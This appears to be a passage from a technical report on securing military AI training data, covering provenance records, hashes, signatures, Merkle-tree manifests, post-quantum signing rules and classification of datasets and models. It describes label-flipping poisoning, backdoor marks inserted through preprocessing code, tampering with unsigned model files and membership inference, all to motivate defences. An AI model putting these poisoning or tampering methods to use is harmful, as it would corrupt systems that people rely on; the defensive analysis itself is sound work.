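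They built this because they found the older formats inadequate. Model cards, the descriptions developers publish with their models, are self-reported and lack integrity checks. SPDX and CycloneDX, the two main formats for software bills of materials, can list a dataset and its hash. But Safronov and colleagues argue that SPDX treats data as static external files and does not distinguish training sets from test sets, that CycloneDX cannot relate one dataset to another, and that neither format cryptographically ties trained parameters to the data used to train them.

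The last criticism matters most for the recogniser, because without that tie a supplier can present a clean dataset alongside a model trained on something else. Even a TAIBOM signature proves only that the supplier asserted the link. Some of the other criticisms look overstated. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) describes SPDX's AI profiles as an extension meant to represent datasets, models and their relationships. Safronov and colleagues also say in their text that CycloneDX offers hash-based checks, but their summary table lists it as having no dataset-level validation. They chose the four use cases for the comparison themselves and report no trial in a working organisation.

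TAIBOM's claim to detect poisoning needs the same caution. Its signatures, like any others, can reveal only changes made after signing. The design depends on dataset providers and signing authorities being trustworthy, and its creators have not yet worked out how to withdraw signatures when a component turns out to be bad. For very large datasets, they suggest signing only a sample of the data blocks, which could miss a small, targeted change.

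No provenance format can guarantee that the data is true. A drone image of a decoy gun at the Zhurihe exercise could have had a complete record, with the correct camera, time and position, a valid signature, and the label "gun" from an honest labeller.

### Signed pictures

Content Credentials store the provenance record inside the picture file. A camera or editing program attaches statements about the file's origin and edits, together with a hash of the content, and signs them. C2PA, a coalition of companies including Adobe, Google and Microsoft, develops the specification and says it is built on established standards, such as the certificates that secure websites (C2PA, 2025). The NSA and its partners recommended the method for tracking media in May 2025, but noted that the metadata cannot show whether content is "true".

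A year later an NSA employee was among the researchers who harshly criticised it in *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues, 2026). They found that they could replace a file's timestamp without detection. Google's Pixel 10 Pro phone left the location outside the signed part of the file, so they were able to insert a false one, which a checking tool displayed without warning. They also found that credentials can expire. One picture from an Arizona government pilot passed its checks in January 2025 and failed them a year later, although the file had not changed.

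The Nikon case shows how a forgery can pass an authenticity check. PetaPixel's *Nikon Can't Fully Solve the Z6 III's C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) reports that Adam Horshack used the camera's multiple-exposure mode to get a genuine Nikon signature on an AI-generated picture of a pug flying an aeroplane. Nikon then revoked all its authenticity certificates, according to Digital Camera World's *Nikon revokes all C2PA image authenticity certificates after major vulnerability exposed*. Months later, Golaszewski and colleagues found that Adobe's checking tool still reported the forged picture's signature as valid, while another tool reported it as invalid. The C2PA specification makes checks for revoked certificates optional. Golaszewski and colleagues conclude that nobody should yet rely on C2PA for high-stakes uses, and a targeting database is surely such a use.

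Researchers at Microsoft, which helped to found C2PA, are more hopeful but share one of these worries. In *Media Integrity and Authentication*, Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026) conclude that a conventional offline camera cannot provide high-confidence provenance, and that trustworthy capture needs a secure enclave in the device to protect the signing process. Military drones often work without a connection, and an enemy who recovers a crashed one has time to study its camera and possibly obtain its signing key.

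Routine preparation for training also breaks an image's credential, because any re-encoding or format conversion invalidates the hash, as *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026) explains. The force should therefore check each credential at intake, using a tool that rejects revoked certificates, and record the result in its own ledger before anyone processes the image.

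If a website has stripped the metadata, a hidden watermark can sometimes recover it. Young and colleagues favour combining a signed record with a watermark that carries an identifier leading to a stored copy of that record. But watermarks alter pixels slightly, so if only one supplier's air-defence pictures carried them, the recogniser might learn to detect the watermark instead of the vehicle.

### Where the trail breaks

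Records of who labelled the data are easily lost, because a contractor may pass the work to another firm and return only the finished labels. The Australian centre advises buyers to identify subcontractors as well as direct suppliers. For a military dataset, the contract should also require a permanent ID number for each labeller and the version of the instructions they followed. Public datasets rarely include these details. *VIDS* (2026), which proposes a documentation standard for medical images, found that four well-known collections met an average of 8% of its provenance requirements. Three of them had no record of who made each annotation. The scores are low partly because the standard is strict and did not exist when researchers built the collections.

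Merging datasets can hide conditions that their creators set. *Don't Trust the Label* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a popular text model, published under a permissive licence, that 1,656 applications use. Of the 21 training datasets its developers declare, nine have no declared licence and three require anything derived from them to keep the same terms. Of the 232,270 chains from dataset to model to application in the study, 62.3% included at least one item with no declared licence.

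Restrictions on use are also lost. Licences written specifically for AI models survived only 4.2% of the steps from model to application. Some of these licences forbid military or surveillance use, so a defence contractor could build on a component whose creator had prohibited such use and find no record of the prohibition.

A dataset's own description can be wrong too. *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets* (2026) found two resources whose descriptions implied that native speakers had written the text, but whose methods sections contradicted this. Whether native speakers wrote the text would matter to a force training a system to translate intercepted messages. The paper recommends that anyone who merges or re-annotates a collection disclose its full provenance chain.

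Synthetic images need a longer record than photographs do. The G7 elements include the method of creation. In practice the force would need to record the generating model's name, version and hash, the design or prompt, and the settings, and link to the record of that model's own training data. Often there will be no such record to link to. In Jewitt and colleagues' licence audit, only 7.1% of the 1,922,385 models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing AI models and datasets, declared a training dataset in the site's metadata.

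### How much documentation is missing

Well-known models do only slightly better. In *What Carries Forward?*, Islam and Zaman (2026) checked the documents for 41 language-model releases against 24 disclosure requirements for initial training. The average release met 8.90 of them. Releases with downloadable parameters but limited access to data and code averaged 5.19, while fully open releases averaged 16.07. For the 27 releases with limited access, developers adequately disclosed the size of the training data in 23 cases, but adequately explained how they had acquired it in only five.

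Disclosure can also get worse from one version to the next. Islam and Zaman compared 24 pairs of successive releases and found that disclosure scores fell in 11, rose in six and stayed the same in seven. Meta's first Llama model came with a list of named data sources and their proportions, but later Llama reports had no equivalent. A buyer may be wrong to assume that an old data description still applies to an upgraded model. Partial disclosures counted as zero in the scoring, and a low score does not mean that the developer kept no records internally.

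Users have also moved towards less documented models. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) found that the share of Hugging Face downloads going to models with disclosed, available training data fell from 79.3% in 2022 to 39% in 2025.

All these audits examined public models and datasets. A military's own data could be better documented, because the military controls the cameras, or worse, because outsiders cannot inspect it. But any military team that starts from a public model inherits the gaps in that model's documentation.

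### Sources the user must not see

A force may have a complete provenance record and still be unable to show it to the people who use the data. An analyst may want to know who supplied a report, but disclosing the name could endanger the informant's life. The record for the recogniser's drone images is as sensitive as the images themselves because it lists the drones' positions.

The usual compromise is to keep the full record on a more highly classified system and show the user a reference number, a NATO grade and perhaps a source description of the kind ODNI requires. The visible part must still be tamper-evident. Content Credentials let a publisher remove a location for privacy by leaving it outside the protected part of the file, and Golaszewski and colleagues used that gap to insert a false location. They suggest handling such removals with additional signatures.

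Another method is to hash each field separately with a random value and sign the list of hashes. The force can then withhold the position while the user verifies the camera and the time, and a false position supplied later will fail the check. The random value stops an enemy from finding the true position by hashing every square on the map until one matches.

Hiding sources also makes it harder to judge whether reports confirm each other. Two reports with the source removed may look independent when both came from the same informant. A fixed pseudonym such as "source 41" would show that they share a source, but an enemy who saw enough of source 41's reports could work out who had access to all the information in them. Instead, a reviewer with access to the full record can compare the sources and tell the analyst only whether the reports are independent, though the analyst cannot check the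 reviewer's judgement.

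## Checking that data has not been altered

The recogniser's provenance record contains hashes of its images and labels, and the owner signs the latest entry. The protection this gives depends on where the force keeps the hashes, what data they cover and who holds the signing keys. Every method of checking for alterations compares the data with a short value that somebody computed from it earlier, and the methods differ mainly in who could forge that value.

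### Four kinds of check

The simplest test for altered data is a checksum. For example, a program can add up all the byte values in an image file and store the total. If a disk fault changes one byte, the total changes. But if an intruder brightens one pixel by five and darkens another by five, the total stays the same. Better checksums, such as the 32-bit code in zip files, miss random damage only about once in 4.3 billion cases. However, their formulas are public and easy to run backwards, so a forger can alter a picture and then adjust four spare bytes to restore the old value.

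A cryptographic hash can reveal whether a file has been altered. SHA-256, the most common one, turns a file of any size into 256 bits, and changing one pixel of an image flips about half of them unpredictably. Finding a second file with the same hash as an existing one would take around 2²⁵⁶ attempts, or about 10⁷⁷. A dishonest supplier has an easier task, because it can prepare both files itself and only needs them to match each other. With SHA-256 that still takes about 2¹²⁸ attempts, which is infeasible, but an ordinary computer can do it for MD5, an older hash that some download pages still use. The supplier could then show an inspector a harmless file and deliver a different one with the same MD5 hash.

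If an engineer keeps the 700,000 drone images in one folder with a list of their SHA-256 hashes, a picture corrupted by the disk will no longer match its hash. But an intruder who can write to the folder can change a picture, compute its new hash with the same public program and replace the old one, and the next check will pass. A supplier's website has the same weakness if it offers a dataset and its hash on one page. To detect such tampering, the force must either keep a copy of the hashes where the intruder cannot write, or use a check that nobody can compute without a secret.

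A keyed hash uses a secret. The usual construction, HMAC, mixes a secret key K into the message m twice:

tag = H((K ⊕ a) ∥ H((K ⊕ b) ∥ m))

Here a and b are fixed public constants, and ⊕ combines two strings bit by bit. Hashing K and m together once would be simpler, but with SHA-256 an attacker could then append data to a message and compute a valid tag for the longer version without knowing K. HMAC is fast, which suits live traffic between two of the force's own devices. A drone can attach a 32-byte tag and a sequence number to each video frame, and the ground station can reject any frame that someone altered, inserted or replayed.

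However, anyone who can check a tag can also make one. If the force gave the ally its key so that the ally could check images, either side could forge the other's data, and neither could prove to an outsider who had done it.

With a digital signature, the signer keeps a private key for signing and hands out a public key that can only check signatures. The ally can sign its 250,000 images, and the force, its contractors and an inspector can verify the signature but not forge it. An attacker must steal the private key, trick the checker into trusting the wrong public key, or reuse old signed data. Last year's dataset still has a valid signature even if the force has since corrected 500 of its labels. The signed statement therefore needs a version number, and the training program must check it against the expected version.

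| Check | What it stops | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Checksum | Disk and transmission faults | Any deliberate change by a competent forger |
| Cryptographic hash | Changes to the data alone | Someone who replaces the data and the hash together |
| Keyed hash | Forgery by anyone without the key | Forgery by anyone who can check it, since they all hold the key |
| Digital signature | Forgery by anyone without the private key, including those who check | A stolen key, an old version, and anything false before signing |

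### One value for a million images

A Merkle tree, a tree of hashes with one value at the top, reveals both that images have been deleted and which ones. If the force instead signed every image separately, an intruder could delete a thousand images along with their signatures, and the remaining signatures would still be valid. A single signed hash of the whole dataset would reveal the deletion but not which images were missing.

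The tree starts from one hash per item, called a leaf. Dahme (2025), in *Poisoned Acoustics*, a paper on recognising vehicles by sound, computes each leaf from the recording's identifier, its label, and the hashes of the raw and processed files. For image i of the recogniser's dataset, with label yᵢ, original file aᵢ and processed file bᵢ, that gives

ℓᵢ = H(idᵢ ∥ yᵢ ∥ H(aᵢ) ∥ H(bᵢ))

The program should give every field a fixed length. Otherwise image 12 with label 31 and image 123 with label 1 would both begin "1231".

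The program then hashes the leaves in pairs. With only four images, the whole tree would be

h₁₂ = H(ℓ₁ ∥ ℓ₂), h₃₄ = H(ℓ₃ ∥ ℓ₄), root = H(h₁₂ ∥ h₃₄)

To prove that image 3 is in the dataset, the force sends ℓ₄ and h₁₂ to an inspector. The inspector computes ℓ₃ from the image and its label, combines it with ℓ₄ to get h₃₄, combines that with h₁₂, and compares the result with the signed root. A proof for a dataset of four images requires two hashes, and each doubling of the dataset adds one. The recogniser's dataset has 1,048,576 (2²⁰) leaves, so proving one image takes 20 hashes, or 640 bytes with SHA-256, whereas a full list of leaves would take 34 megabytes.

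If an intruder changes one label from "air-defence vehicle" to "lorry", the image's leaf and every value on the path from it to the root change, 21 values in all. To keep the root the same, the intruder would need two different inputs with the same hash somewhere on that path. If the force has kept the old tree, it can find the altered label in 20 steps by comparing the hashes of the tree's two halves with the old ones, then repeating this within whichever half differs.

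The force cannot use an ordinary tree to prove that an image is absent, which the ally would want to know after withdrawing one. If the force sorts the leaves by image number, it can show the ally the neighbouring leaves on either side of the missing number. The ally would still have to trust, or check, that the force sorted the leaves correctly.

### Everything that shapes the result

An intruder can damage the recogniser without altering the stored images or labels, by changing the split file or the preprocessing code. The split file assigns each image to training or testing. If an intruder removed every snowy picture of the air-defence vehicle from training, the model would recognise it poorly in winter, and removing those pictures from the test as well would hide the damage. Altered preprocessing code could stamp a small mark on chosen images after the force had verified the originals.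 Dahme rates the split file as highly exposed to attacks through labels, and the preprocessing code as highly exposed to backdoors.

The force should therefore sign a manifest, a short file that lists the tree's root together with hashes of the split, the preprocessing and training code, and their settings. The manifest should also include the version number, the date and the hash of the previous manifest. The NSA and its partners also want signatures on the data used for fine-tuning and other later adjustments, including human feedback. For the recogniser, that would cover field corrections.

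The same applies when the force releases the finished model. A release contains large parameter files and several small text files, and developers often sign only the large files. In *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications*, Arif, Lou and Zheng (2026) altered the unsigned text files that accompany language and image models and left the parameters unchanged. Two files that each looked harmless changed what the user saw when they were used together, in most tests by adding a visible notice. With no defence, the change appeared in 91–100% of outputs across five recent models. When the signatures covered the parameters or software packages but not those text files, it still appeared in 75–82%.

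A signature cannot protect a file it does not cover, so it is odd that partial signing helped at all. Arif and colleagues attribute the shortfall from 100% to differences in how each task displays, reads and filters the answer, so the fall is weak evidence that partial signing works. They argue that signing the whole bundle blocks the attack by construction, because any edit to a signed file makes the check fail, but this holds only if the attacker is not the person who signs the bundle.

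For the recogniser, one of the small files might match each output number to a vehicle name. Anyone who swapped two lines in that file could make the system report every air-defence vehicle as a lorry, and the parameters would be unchanged and their signature still valid. A sound release manifest lists every file, and the installer rejects the release if a file is missing, altered or not on the list.

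Sigstore, the signing tool that Arif and colleagues considered, ties signatures to a verified identity and records them in a log. Its usual log is public, so a force with classified models would have to run a private one. The force has to configure any signing tool it uses to include the small files, and should check which signature algorithms the tool supports.

### From the camera to the training run

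The checks only work if they form an unbroken series. If nobody hashed the images until they reached the data centre, a matching hash would show only that they had not changed since arriving there. The procedure for the recogniser might run as follows.

1. The drone's recorder hashes each image at capture, and the crew signs the list of hashes after landing.
2. At every hand-over, the receiver checks the sender's signature, recomputes the hashes and signs for what arrived.
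3. Anyone who crops, relabels or otherwise revises an item signs the new version with their own key.
4. When a dataset version is ready, an engineer builds the tree, the data owner signs the manifest, and an independent inspector receives a copy of the root.
5. Before every training run, the program checks the manifest's signature, certificate and version, then recomputes the root from the files.
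6. If anything fails to match, the program stops and keeps the files as evidence.

The NSA and its partners want the person who made a revision to sign it. A shared team key would show that someone on the team changed a label, but not who.

Checking the data before each run takes little time. If each image is one megabyte, the dataset is about a terabyte, and a machine that hashes 500 megabytes a second will finish in about 35 minutes. The program must hash the same copy it trains on. If it checks the shared store and reads the files again an hour later, an intruder could swap them in between.

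Most mismatches will probably have innocent causes, such as re-saved pictures. Engineers with a deadline will therefore be tempted to recompute the root and carry on, which would approve whatever had changed. Only the data owner should be able to sign a new manifest, and only after someone has explained the mismatch.

Operational data needs checking too. The keyed tags described above protect live video, and a planning assistant can check each document's signature when retrieving it. A signature on the whole store is less useful if people add documents every few minutes, because each addition requires a new signed root.

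### Keeping keys and cancelling them

An intruder who obtains the private key can sign any dataset. The force should keep the key in a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device that signs on request but does not release the key. An intruder who controls a computer connected to the module may still be able to request signatures, so a person should approve each manifest at the device. The training program needs only public keys, and should receive them by a different route from the data.

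Giving the ally, the labelling firm, the data owner and the release team separate keys limits the damage from one stolen key. For the most important manifests, the program can require two people to sign, each with their own key. This gives much the same protection as a "threshold signature", a single signature that several people make together using parts of one key. US national security systems have no general approval to use threshold signatures, according to the NSA's *Commercial National Security Algorithm Suite 2.0 and Quantum Computing FAQ* (2024).

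If someone steals a key, its owner revokes the key's certificate, and every checking program has to receive notice of the revocation. The Nikon forgery described earlier still passed one tool's check months after Nikon had revoked its certificates. The checking program should therefore stop if it cannot get a recent revocation list. This rule is reasonable in a data centre but harder to apply to a drone that works offline for days. The force could load a new list before each mission and let the drone use it for a fixed time, accepting that the drone would not receive any revocations made in the meantime.

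Revocation also casts doubt on older signatures. Suppose the labelling firm discovers on 20 June that someone stole its key around 1 May. The thief can backdate a forged delivery to March, so the dates inside the files don't prove when they were signed. The force can still trust deliveries whose roots the inspector received before May. It has to check the rest again, and the firm has to sign them with a new key.

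### Choosing a signature that will last

Most signatures in use today depend on RSA or elliptic curves. A sufficiently powerful quantum computer could work out the private key from the public one, letting its owner sign in the victim's name. Nobody is known to have such a machine, and experts disagree about when one might exist. Dahme warns of "harvest now, forge later", in which an enemy collects signed manifests today and forges provenance records once it can. This matters for training data because investigators may need to trace a model's origins ten years later. Quantum computers weaken hashes much less, so a forged manifest would still not match a root that the inspector had received at the time.

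The Pentagon's post-quantum strategy (Department of War, 2026) lists the related danger of malware reaching weapons through software updates with forged signatures. A recogniser's new parameters would also be delivered through software updates.

The Commercial National Security Algorithm Suite 2.0 (CNSA 2.0) lists the methods the NSA has approved for national security systems. The methods relevant to integrity are below.

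| Purpose | Approved method | Restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Hashing | SHA-384 or SHA-512 | SHA-3 only for internal hardware checks or inside another approved algorithm |
| Signing anything | ML-DSA-87 | No use of HashML-DSA, a variant that compresses the message in its own way |
| Signing software and firmware | LMS or XMSS, as well as ML-DSA-87 | The signer may use each one-time key only once |

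The rules are the same at every classification level, so SHA-256 hashes are too short for general use in these systems. With SHA-384, the recogniser's 20-hash proof grows from 640 to 960 bytes. An ML-DSA-87 signature is 4,627 bytes long, so separate signatures for all the images would take up nearly five gigabytes. This is another reason to sign only the manifest.

The LMS and XMSS signature schemes rely only on hashes. Each uses a Merkle tree whose leaves are one-time signing keys, and using a key twice can let an attacker forge signatures. Restoring a signing device from an old backup could cause such reuse, so the NSA wants hardware to track which keys have been used and backup procedures to prevent reuse. It approves these schemes only for software and firmware. A model file is arguably software, but a dataset is not. ML-DSA-87 is not restricted to software and firmware, so it can be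 used for both.

New purchases for national security systems must comply with CNSA 2.0 from 1 January 2027. By the end of 2030, owners must phase out equipment that cannot support it, and by the end of 2031 they must use its algorithms everywhere, though the NSA can make exceptions to both deadlines. The Department of War applies the 2030 and 2031 dates to all its systems, but only national security systems have to use CNSA 2.0. dig.watch's *US sets post-quantum cryptography deadlines for federal systems* reports that a 2026 executive order gives civilian agencies' most important systems until 31 December 2031 to switch to post-quantum digital signatures, a year longer than for key exchange.

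Products with quantum-resistant signatures may not be ready. Ivezic (2026), in *MITRE PQC Capability Development Report*, reports that MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government, found suppliers already shipping quantum-resistant key exchange while signatures lagged.

Signatures are also harder to introduce gradually than encryption. In *CNSA 2.0 and New Security Requirements*, a set of slides on the NSA's plans, Stern (2026) explains that when 99% of devices have changed their encryption, about 98% of communications are safe, because both ends must have changed (0.99 × 0.99). But if 1% of identities still use old signatures, an attacker can forge one of them to get into the network. The force could sign its own manifests with ML-DSA-87 and still be exposed if its training program accepted the ally's elliptic-curve signatures. Stern concludes that little will solve this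 except revoking the old credentials or letting them expire. The Pentagon plans to set up a quantum-resistant root for its own certificates in 2027.

On 30 November 2026, just before the January deadline, Anthropic published a weakness in the mathematics behind ML-DSA that it had found using unreleased Claude models (Otto, *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention*, 2026). ML-DSA depends on problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Anthropic found a quantum attack on some of these problems, and the computation it needs grows much more slowly with the size of the lattice than experts had believed. At the sizes in use, the attack still needs vastly more computation than older attacks that are already impractical, according to the Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026).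 The group expects improvements soon and does not know whether they will threaten the standards.

Two days later the NSA told owners and suppliers of national security systems to move faster to quantum-resistant encryption. It asked them to list every public-key algorithm they use, modernise their certificate systems and decide what to do about equipment they cannot update, according to *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026). The NSA and two other US bodies said in a joint statement that the advances posed no "immediate and widespread threat". Continuing the move makes sense because a quantum computer would break RSA and elliptic curves with far fewer resources than the new attack needs.

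Experts disagree more about hybrids, which combine two algorithms so that an attacker has to break both. The Cryptography Incident Review Group encourages them if the algorithms have different mathematical foundations. In its 2024 guidance, the NSA told owners not to use them on mission systems except where it recommends one for compatibility. It argued that more products fail through faulty implementation than through broken mathematics, and that hybrids add complexity. Much of that complexity comes from two computers having to agree on a method during a live connection. Adding a second signature to a dataset manifest needs no such negotiation, so the argument for hybrids is stronger for manifests than for network links, although an American owner would still need the NSA's permission.

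Any force can take two easier precautions. It can name the signature algorithm in each manifest and keep the means to re-sign old manifests with a new algorithm. It can also keep sending roots to the inspector, because that record depends on the hash function and would still be valid if ML-DSA were broken.

### Forty-eight false labels

Dahme also tested what happens when nobody checks the labels. The data consisted of about 9,600 recordings of single vehicles at road junctions in Melbourne. Cars made up 84.4% of them and trucks 2.7%, or about 260 recordings. Dahme changed 48 truck labels to "car", trained a small neural network on the result, and repeated this with three random starting points. The network then classified 95.7% of the trucks in the test set as cars, compared with almost none when the labels were correct. Overall accuracy was 87.6% both with and without the false labels,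 since trucks are too rare to affect it much.

Dahme emphasises that the 48 labels are 0.5% of the dataset. But only about 182 of the trucks were in the training set, so the attack falsified about 26% of the truck examples. The same share of the recogniser's air-defence class would be about 2,800 labels. A bribed labeller could still falsify that many, though someone might notice.

There are reasons to be cautious about the 95.7%. Always answering "car" would be right about 84% of the time, so the network was weak even before the attack. If it had recognised most trucks before the attack, losing nearly all of them should have lowered accuracy by about 2.6 percentage points, yet the reported accuracy did not change. Perhaps the network was already mistaking many trucks for buses. Dahme doesn't report how many trucks it classified correctly before the attack.

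More false labels also made no clear difference: 96 gave a success rate of 94.9%, and 192 gave 95.7% again. However, 192 is more than the roughly 182 truck examples available for training, and the paper does not explain how that is possible. The test set was also small. In a variant that added a hidden mark to the altered recordings, the success rate was 94.87%, which is what 37 trucks out of 39 would give. The experiment is reasonable evidence that an attacker can use false labels to ruin a model's recognition of a rare class with little effort, but the exact rate may not apply to a larger or better model.

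Dahme's proposed defence combines most of the methods above. Each stage of the pipeline signs its output before the next stage uses it. A Merkle root covers the labels and files. The owner publishes the root in an append-only log, and the training program aborts if the root does not match. Dahme wrote the code for the tree, and the code stops when someone alters the list of labels. A US national security system would need a stronger hash function and a stronger signature setting, because CNSA 2.0 does not allow Dahme's choices, SHA-256 and ML-DSA-65. Dahme also offers a blockchain as one place to publish the root, but the NSA has not given blockchains general approval.

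A more serious problem is that the design cannot stop all the attackers Dahme has in mind, who include a compromised labelling firm. Dahme claims that the signed pipeline removes the trust such a firm exploits, but it does so only if the tampering happens after the first signature. If labeller 208 marks 2,800 air-defence vehicles as lorries and the firm then signs its delivery, the leaves will include the false labels. The root will match and every signature will be valid in the checks before this training run and all later ones.

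Once someone had discovered the fraud, the signatures would stop the firm from denying that it had sent the false labels. To discover it, someone would have to look at the pictures again or notice that the model was failing on one kind of vehicle.

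## Classifying training data, models and outputs

Hashes and signatures can show that the recogniser's images are unchanged, but they do not stop unauthorised people from reading them. Before a force restricts access, it has to decide how much harm disclosure would do. This decision is called classification, and governments developed the rules for it with paper documents in mind. The rules suit datasets fairly well but trained models poorly, because nobody can tell what a model would reveal by reading its parameters.

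### Levels, restrictions and who decides

Executive Order 13526, issued in 2009, defines the US classification levels by the harm that officials could reasonably expect from disclosure. The expected harm is damage to national security for Confidential information, serious damage for Secret, and exceptionally grave damage for Top Secret. NATO uses similar levels and adds a lower one, NATO Restricted. The United States has no equivalent level, but officials must also protect "controlled unclassified information".

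Handling restrictions narrow the audience further. They may limit a picture to certain nationalities or to people working on a named programme, or require the originator's consent before anyone passes it on. People must also have a need to know, so a Secret clearance does not entitle its holder to every Secret file.

An original classification decision is the first ruling that a piece of information needs protection, and only designated officials can make one. They usually record their rulings in a classification guide. Everyone else makes derivative decisions, carrying existing markings over to new material by following the guide or the source document. An engineer who crops a Secret drone image makes a derivative decision, and the crop remains Secret unless the guide provides otherwise. If the crop removes the only sensitive part, the engineer can ask for a lower marking but cannot grant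 it.

Classification by compilation covers items that are harmless separately but reveal a secret together. Under the US order, the combination must reveal an association or relationship that the separate items do not, and that itself meets the standard for classification. For example, one drone picture with its position shows where one aircraft was at one moment. A year of such pictures shows which valleys the force watches and how often, and which it ignores.

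Nobody can check for this effect item by item. The recogniser's 1,048,576 images form about 550 billion pairs, and it may take hundreds of images together to reveal something sensitive. The classification guide therefore has to be based on the questions someone could answer from the collection, such as "where does the force not fly?" The owner should reassess what those questions are whenever the collection grows or gains a new kind of metadata.

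An enemy could learn little from a single error by a vehicle-recognition model, but could use a table of its error rates by angle, weather and camouflage to work out how to hide. Anyone who recovers the model from a crashed drone can produce a similar table by running it on pictures of their own vehicles. It would therefore be inconsistent to mark the table Secret and let ordinary drones carry the model as unclassified. A model may need protection because of what it can and cannot recognise, even if every training image came from a public website.

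### Tying the level to the data

Software needs a security marking such as "SECRET" in a fixed format. NATO's standard, STANAG 4774, defines a confidentiality label, which is separate from the labels that name vehicles. A simplified confidentiality label for one of the force's images might contain the following:

| Field | Example | How software uses it |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | NATO | Identifies the rulebook that gives the other values their meaning |
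| Classification | Secret | Compares it with the user's clearance |
| Releasable to | The force's country, the ally's country | Accepts a user from any country listed |
| Programme | HERON (invented) | Requires the user to belong to every programme listed |
| Created | 14 March 2026 | Shows which version of the rules applied |

The policy field is needed because countries use the same words differently. Without it, a program might treat one country's "Restricted" as equal to another country's "Confidential".

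A companion standard, STANAG 4778, covers binding, which means tying the label to the data it describes. The label can sit inside the file, both can go into a shared container, or the label can stay in a separate file that points to the data. A plain link is easy to break, since anyone who can edit it can substitute an "Unclassified" label. A cryptographic binding prevents this by signing the two together:

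s = Sign(H(label ∥ H(data)))

If someone changes the picture or the label, or moves the label to another picture, the signature no longer matches. A matching signature does not show that the classification level originally chosen was right.

Preparing images for training tends to strip labels out. A program that converts pictures into arrays of numbers usually keeps the pixels and discards everything else in the file. The simplest remedy is to hold the confidentiality label outside the picture and add its hash, cᵢ, to the image's leaf in the Merkle tree described earlier:

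ℓᵢ = H(idᵢ ∥ yᵢ ∥ cᵢ ∥ H(aᵢ) ∥ H(bᵢ))

An intruder who lowered the classification of one image would then change the signed root. Before training starts, the training program can also read all the labels and stop if any image is classified above the level of the machine it is running on.

Software can label a combined dataset by taking the highest classification of any item, the countries that appear on every item's release list, and every programme that appears on any item. If one image is releasable to countries A, B and C and another to A, C and D, the combined set is releasable only to A and C. A single image with a short release list can therefore exclude an ally from a set of a million images. The resulting label is only a minimum, because this method doesn't account for compilations that warrant a higher classification than any of their parts.

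### What level a trained model has

The NSA and its partners advise generally giving an AI system's output the same classification as its input data, in preference to building separate guardrails. This rule is simple and avoids relying on a filter to detect secrets in the output. But it doesn't cover the model's parameters, and "input data" could mean only the user's question or also the training data.

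The narrow reading is unsafe. If a model trained on Secret reports receives an unclassified question, its answer may still contain something from those reports. A cautious owner would therefore use

level of output ≥ max(training data, question, retrieved documents)

and give the parameters at least the level of the training data. Compilation can raise an answer further, since a model that combines twenty Confidential reports may state a conclusion that deserves Secret.

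This caution is needed because models can reproduce their training data. A language model writes by repeatedly estimating the probability of each possible next word. Suppose a 20-word sentence appeared many times in the training data, and the model now gives each correct next word a probability of 0.9. Someone who supplies the words just before the sentence will get all of it in about one attempt in eight (0.9²⁰). If each word had a probability of 0.1, the chance would be one in 10²⁰. Researchers have recovered personal details and long passages from public language models by exploiting this difference.

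Models tend to memorise text that is repeated or unusual, and they retain little of the exact wording of most other documents. German (2026) therefore overstates the risk in the Fortune article *These startups are racing to make AI safe* by writing that the right prompting could reveal the contents of any confidential file used in training. But the owner cannot know in advance which Secret sentences a model has memorised, and failing to extract one in testing does not prove that it is absent, so it is reasonable to treat the whole model as Secret.

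The recogniser cannot recite an image, because it returns only a score for each vehicle type. Model inversion might recover a blurred, typical picture of a class. A more specific danger is membership inference. Models usually have a lower loss on examples they have trained on, so the simplest attack guesses that a picture was in the training data (a "member") whenever

ℓ(f(x; θ), y) < τ

where τ is a threshold the attacker chooses. A low threshold gives few false alarms but misses most of the real members.

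The attack can be useful even though the attacker must already have the picture to test it. Suppose an informant photographed the inside of a vehicle depot, and the enemy's security service finds the same photograph on a suspect's phone. A positive result from a captured recogniser would suggest that the force had received the photograph.

How much the enemy learns depends on what it already suspects. In a hypothetical case, the attack flags 1% of photographs that were in the training data and 0.01% of those that weren't. If the enemy tests 10,000 photographs, ten of which were in the training data, it should expect about 0.1 correct flags and one false one, so a flagged photograph has a 9% chance of having been in the data. If it tests only the photograph from the phone and already thinks there is a 50% chance that it was in the data, a flag raises that probability to 99%. The attack misses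 99% of the photographs that were in the data, but the informant could hardly rely on theirs being missed.

### Five thousand Secret images

Suppose the force treats its dataset and recogniser as unclassified but for official use only, having accepted the risk that an enemy might study a crashed drone. An intelligence agency then offers 5,000 satellite images of the rare air-defence vehicle. The images are classified Secret because they show how much detail the satellite can resolve. They would make up less than 0.5% of the enlarged dataset but almost a third of its 15,486 air-defence images, so the force has good reason to want them.

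The simplest choice is to add the satellite images and treat the combined dataset and the new model as Secret. The original million images keep their own markings, and unclassified copies can stay where they are. However, every drone that carries the new model also carries Secret material, so losing one over enemy territory becomes a security breach. Engineers and testers need clearances, and the ally can receive the model only if the satellite images are releasable to it. Under the rule on outputs, even the word "lorry" on an operator's screen is Secret, although an official could write an exception into the guide.

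The force could instead keep two models. It would leave the present recogniser as it is, copy it to a Secret network, and train the copy further on the satellite images. Training on those images alone might make the copy report air-defence vehicles everywhere, so engineers would mix in perhaps 45,000 ordinary pictures. The extra training would take little computing. Ten passes over the mixed set of 50,000 would process 500,000 pictures, or 1.6% of the roughly 31 million processed in the original training, if that used each of its 1,048,576 images 30 times. Testing, signing and updating two models indefinitely would cost more, and the drones would still carry the weaker one.

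With two models, engineers may also be tempted to save time by using the Secret model to label new unclassified images and then training the drone model on those labels. That would pass some of what the Secret model learned to the drone model, and the labels are also outputs of a Secret system. Data and models can move from the unclassified network to the Secret one after a scan for malicious code, but nothing should move the other way without an authorised review.

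The last option is to keep the satellite images out of training and retrieve them when needed. A program converts each image into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for similar images. When an analyst on the Secret network has a doubtful drone image, the system compares its embedding with the 5,000 stored ones and shows the closest matches. The embeddings need the same protection as the images because they come from Secret material. A drone flying without a link to the Secret store can't use this method.

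| | One Secret model | Two models | Retrieval |
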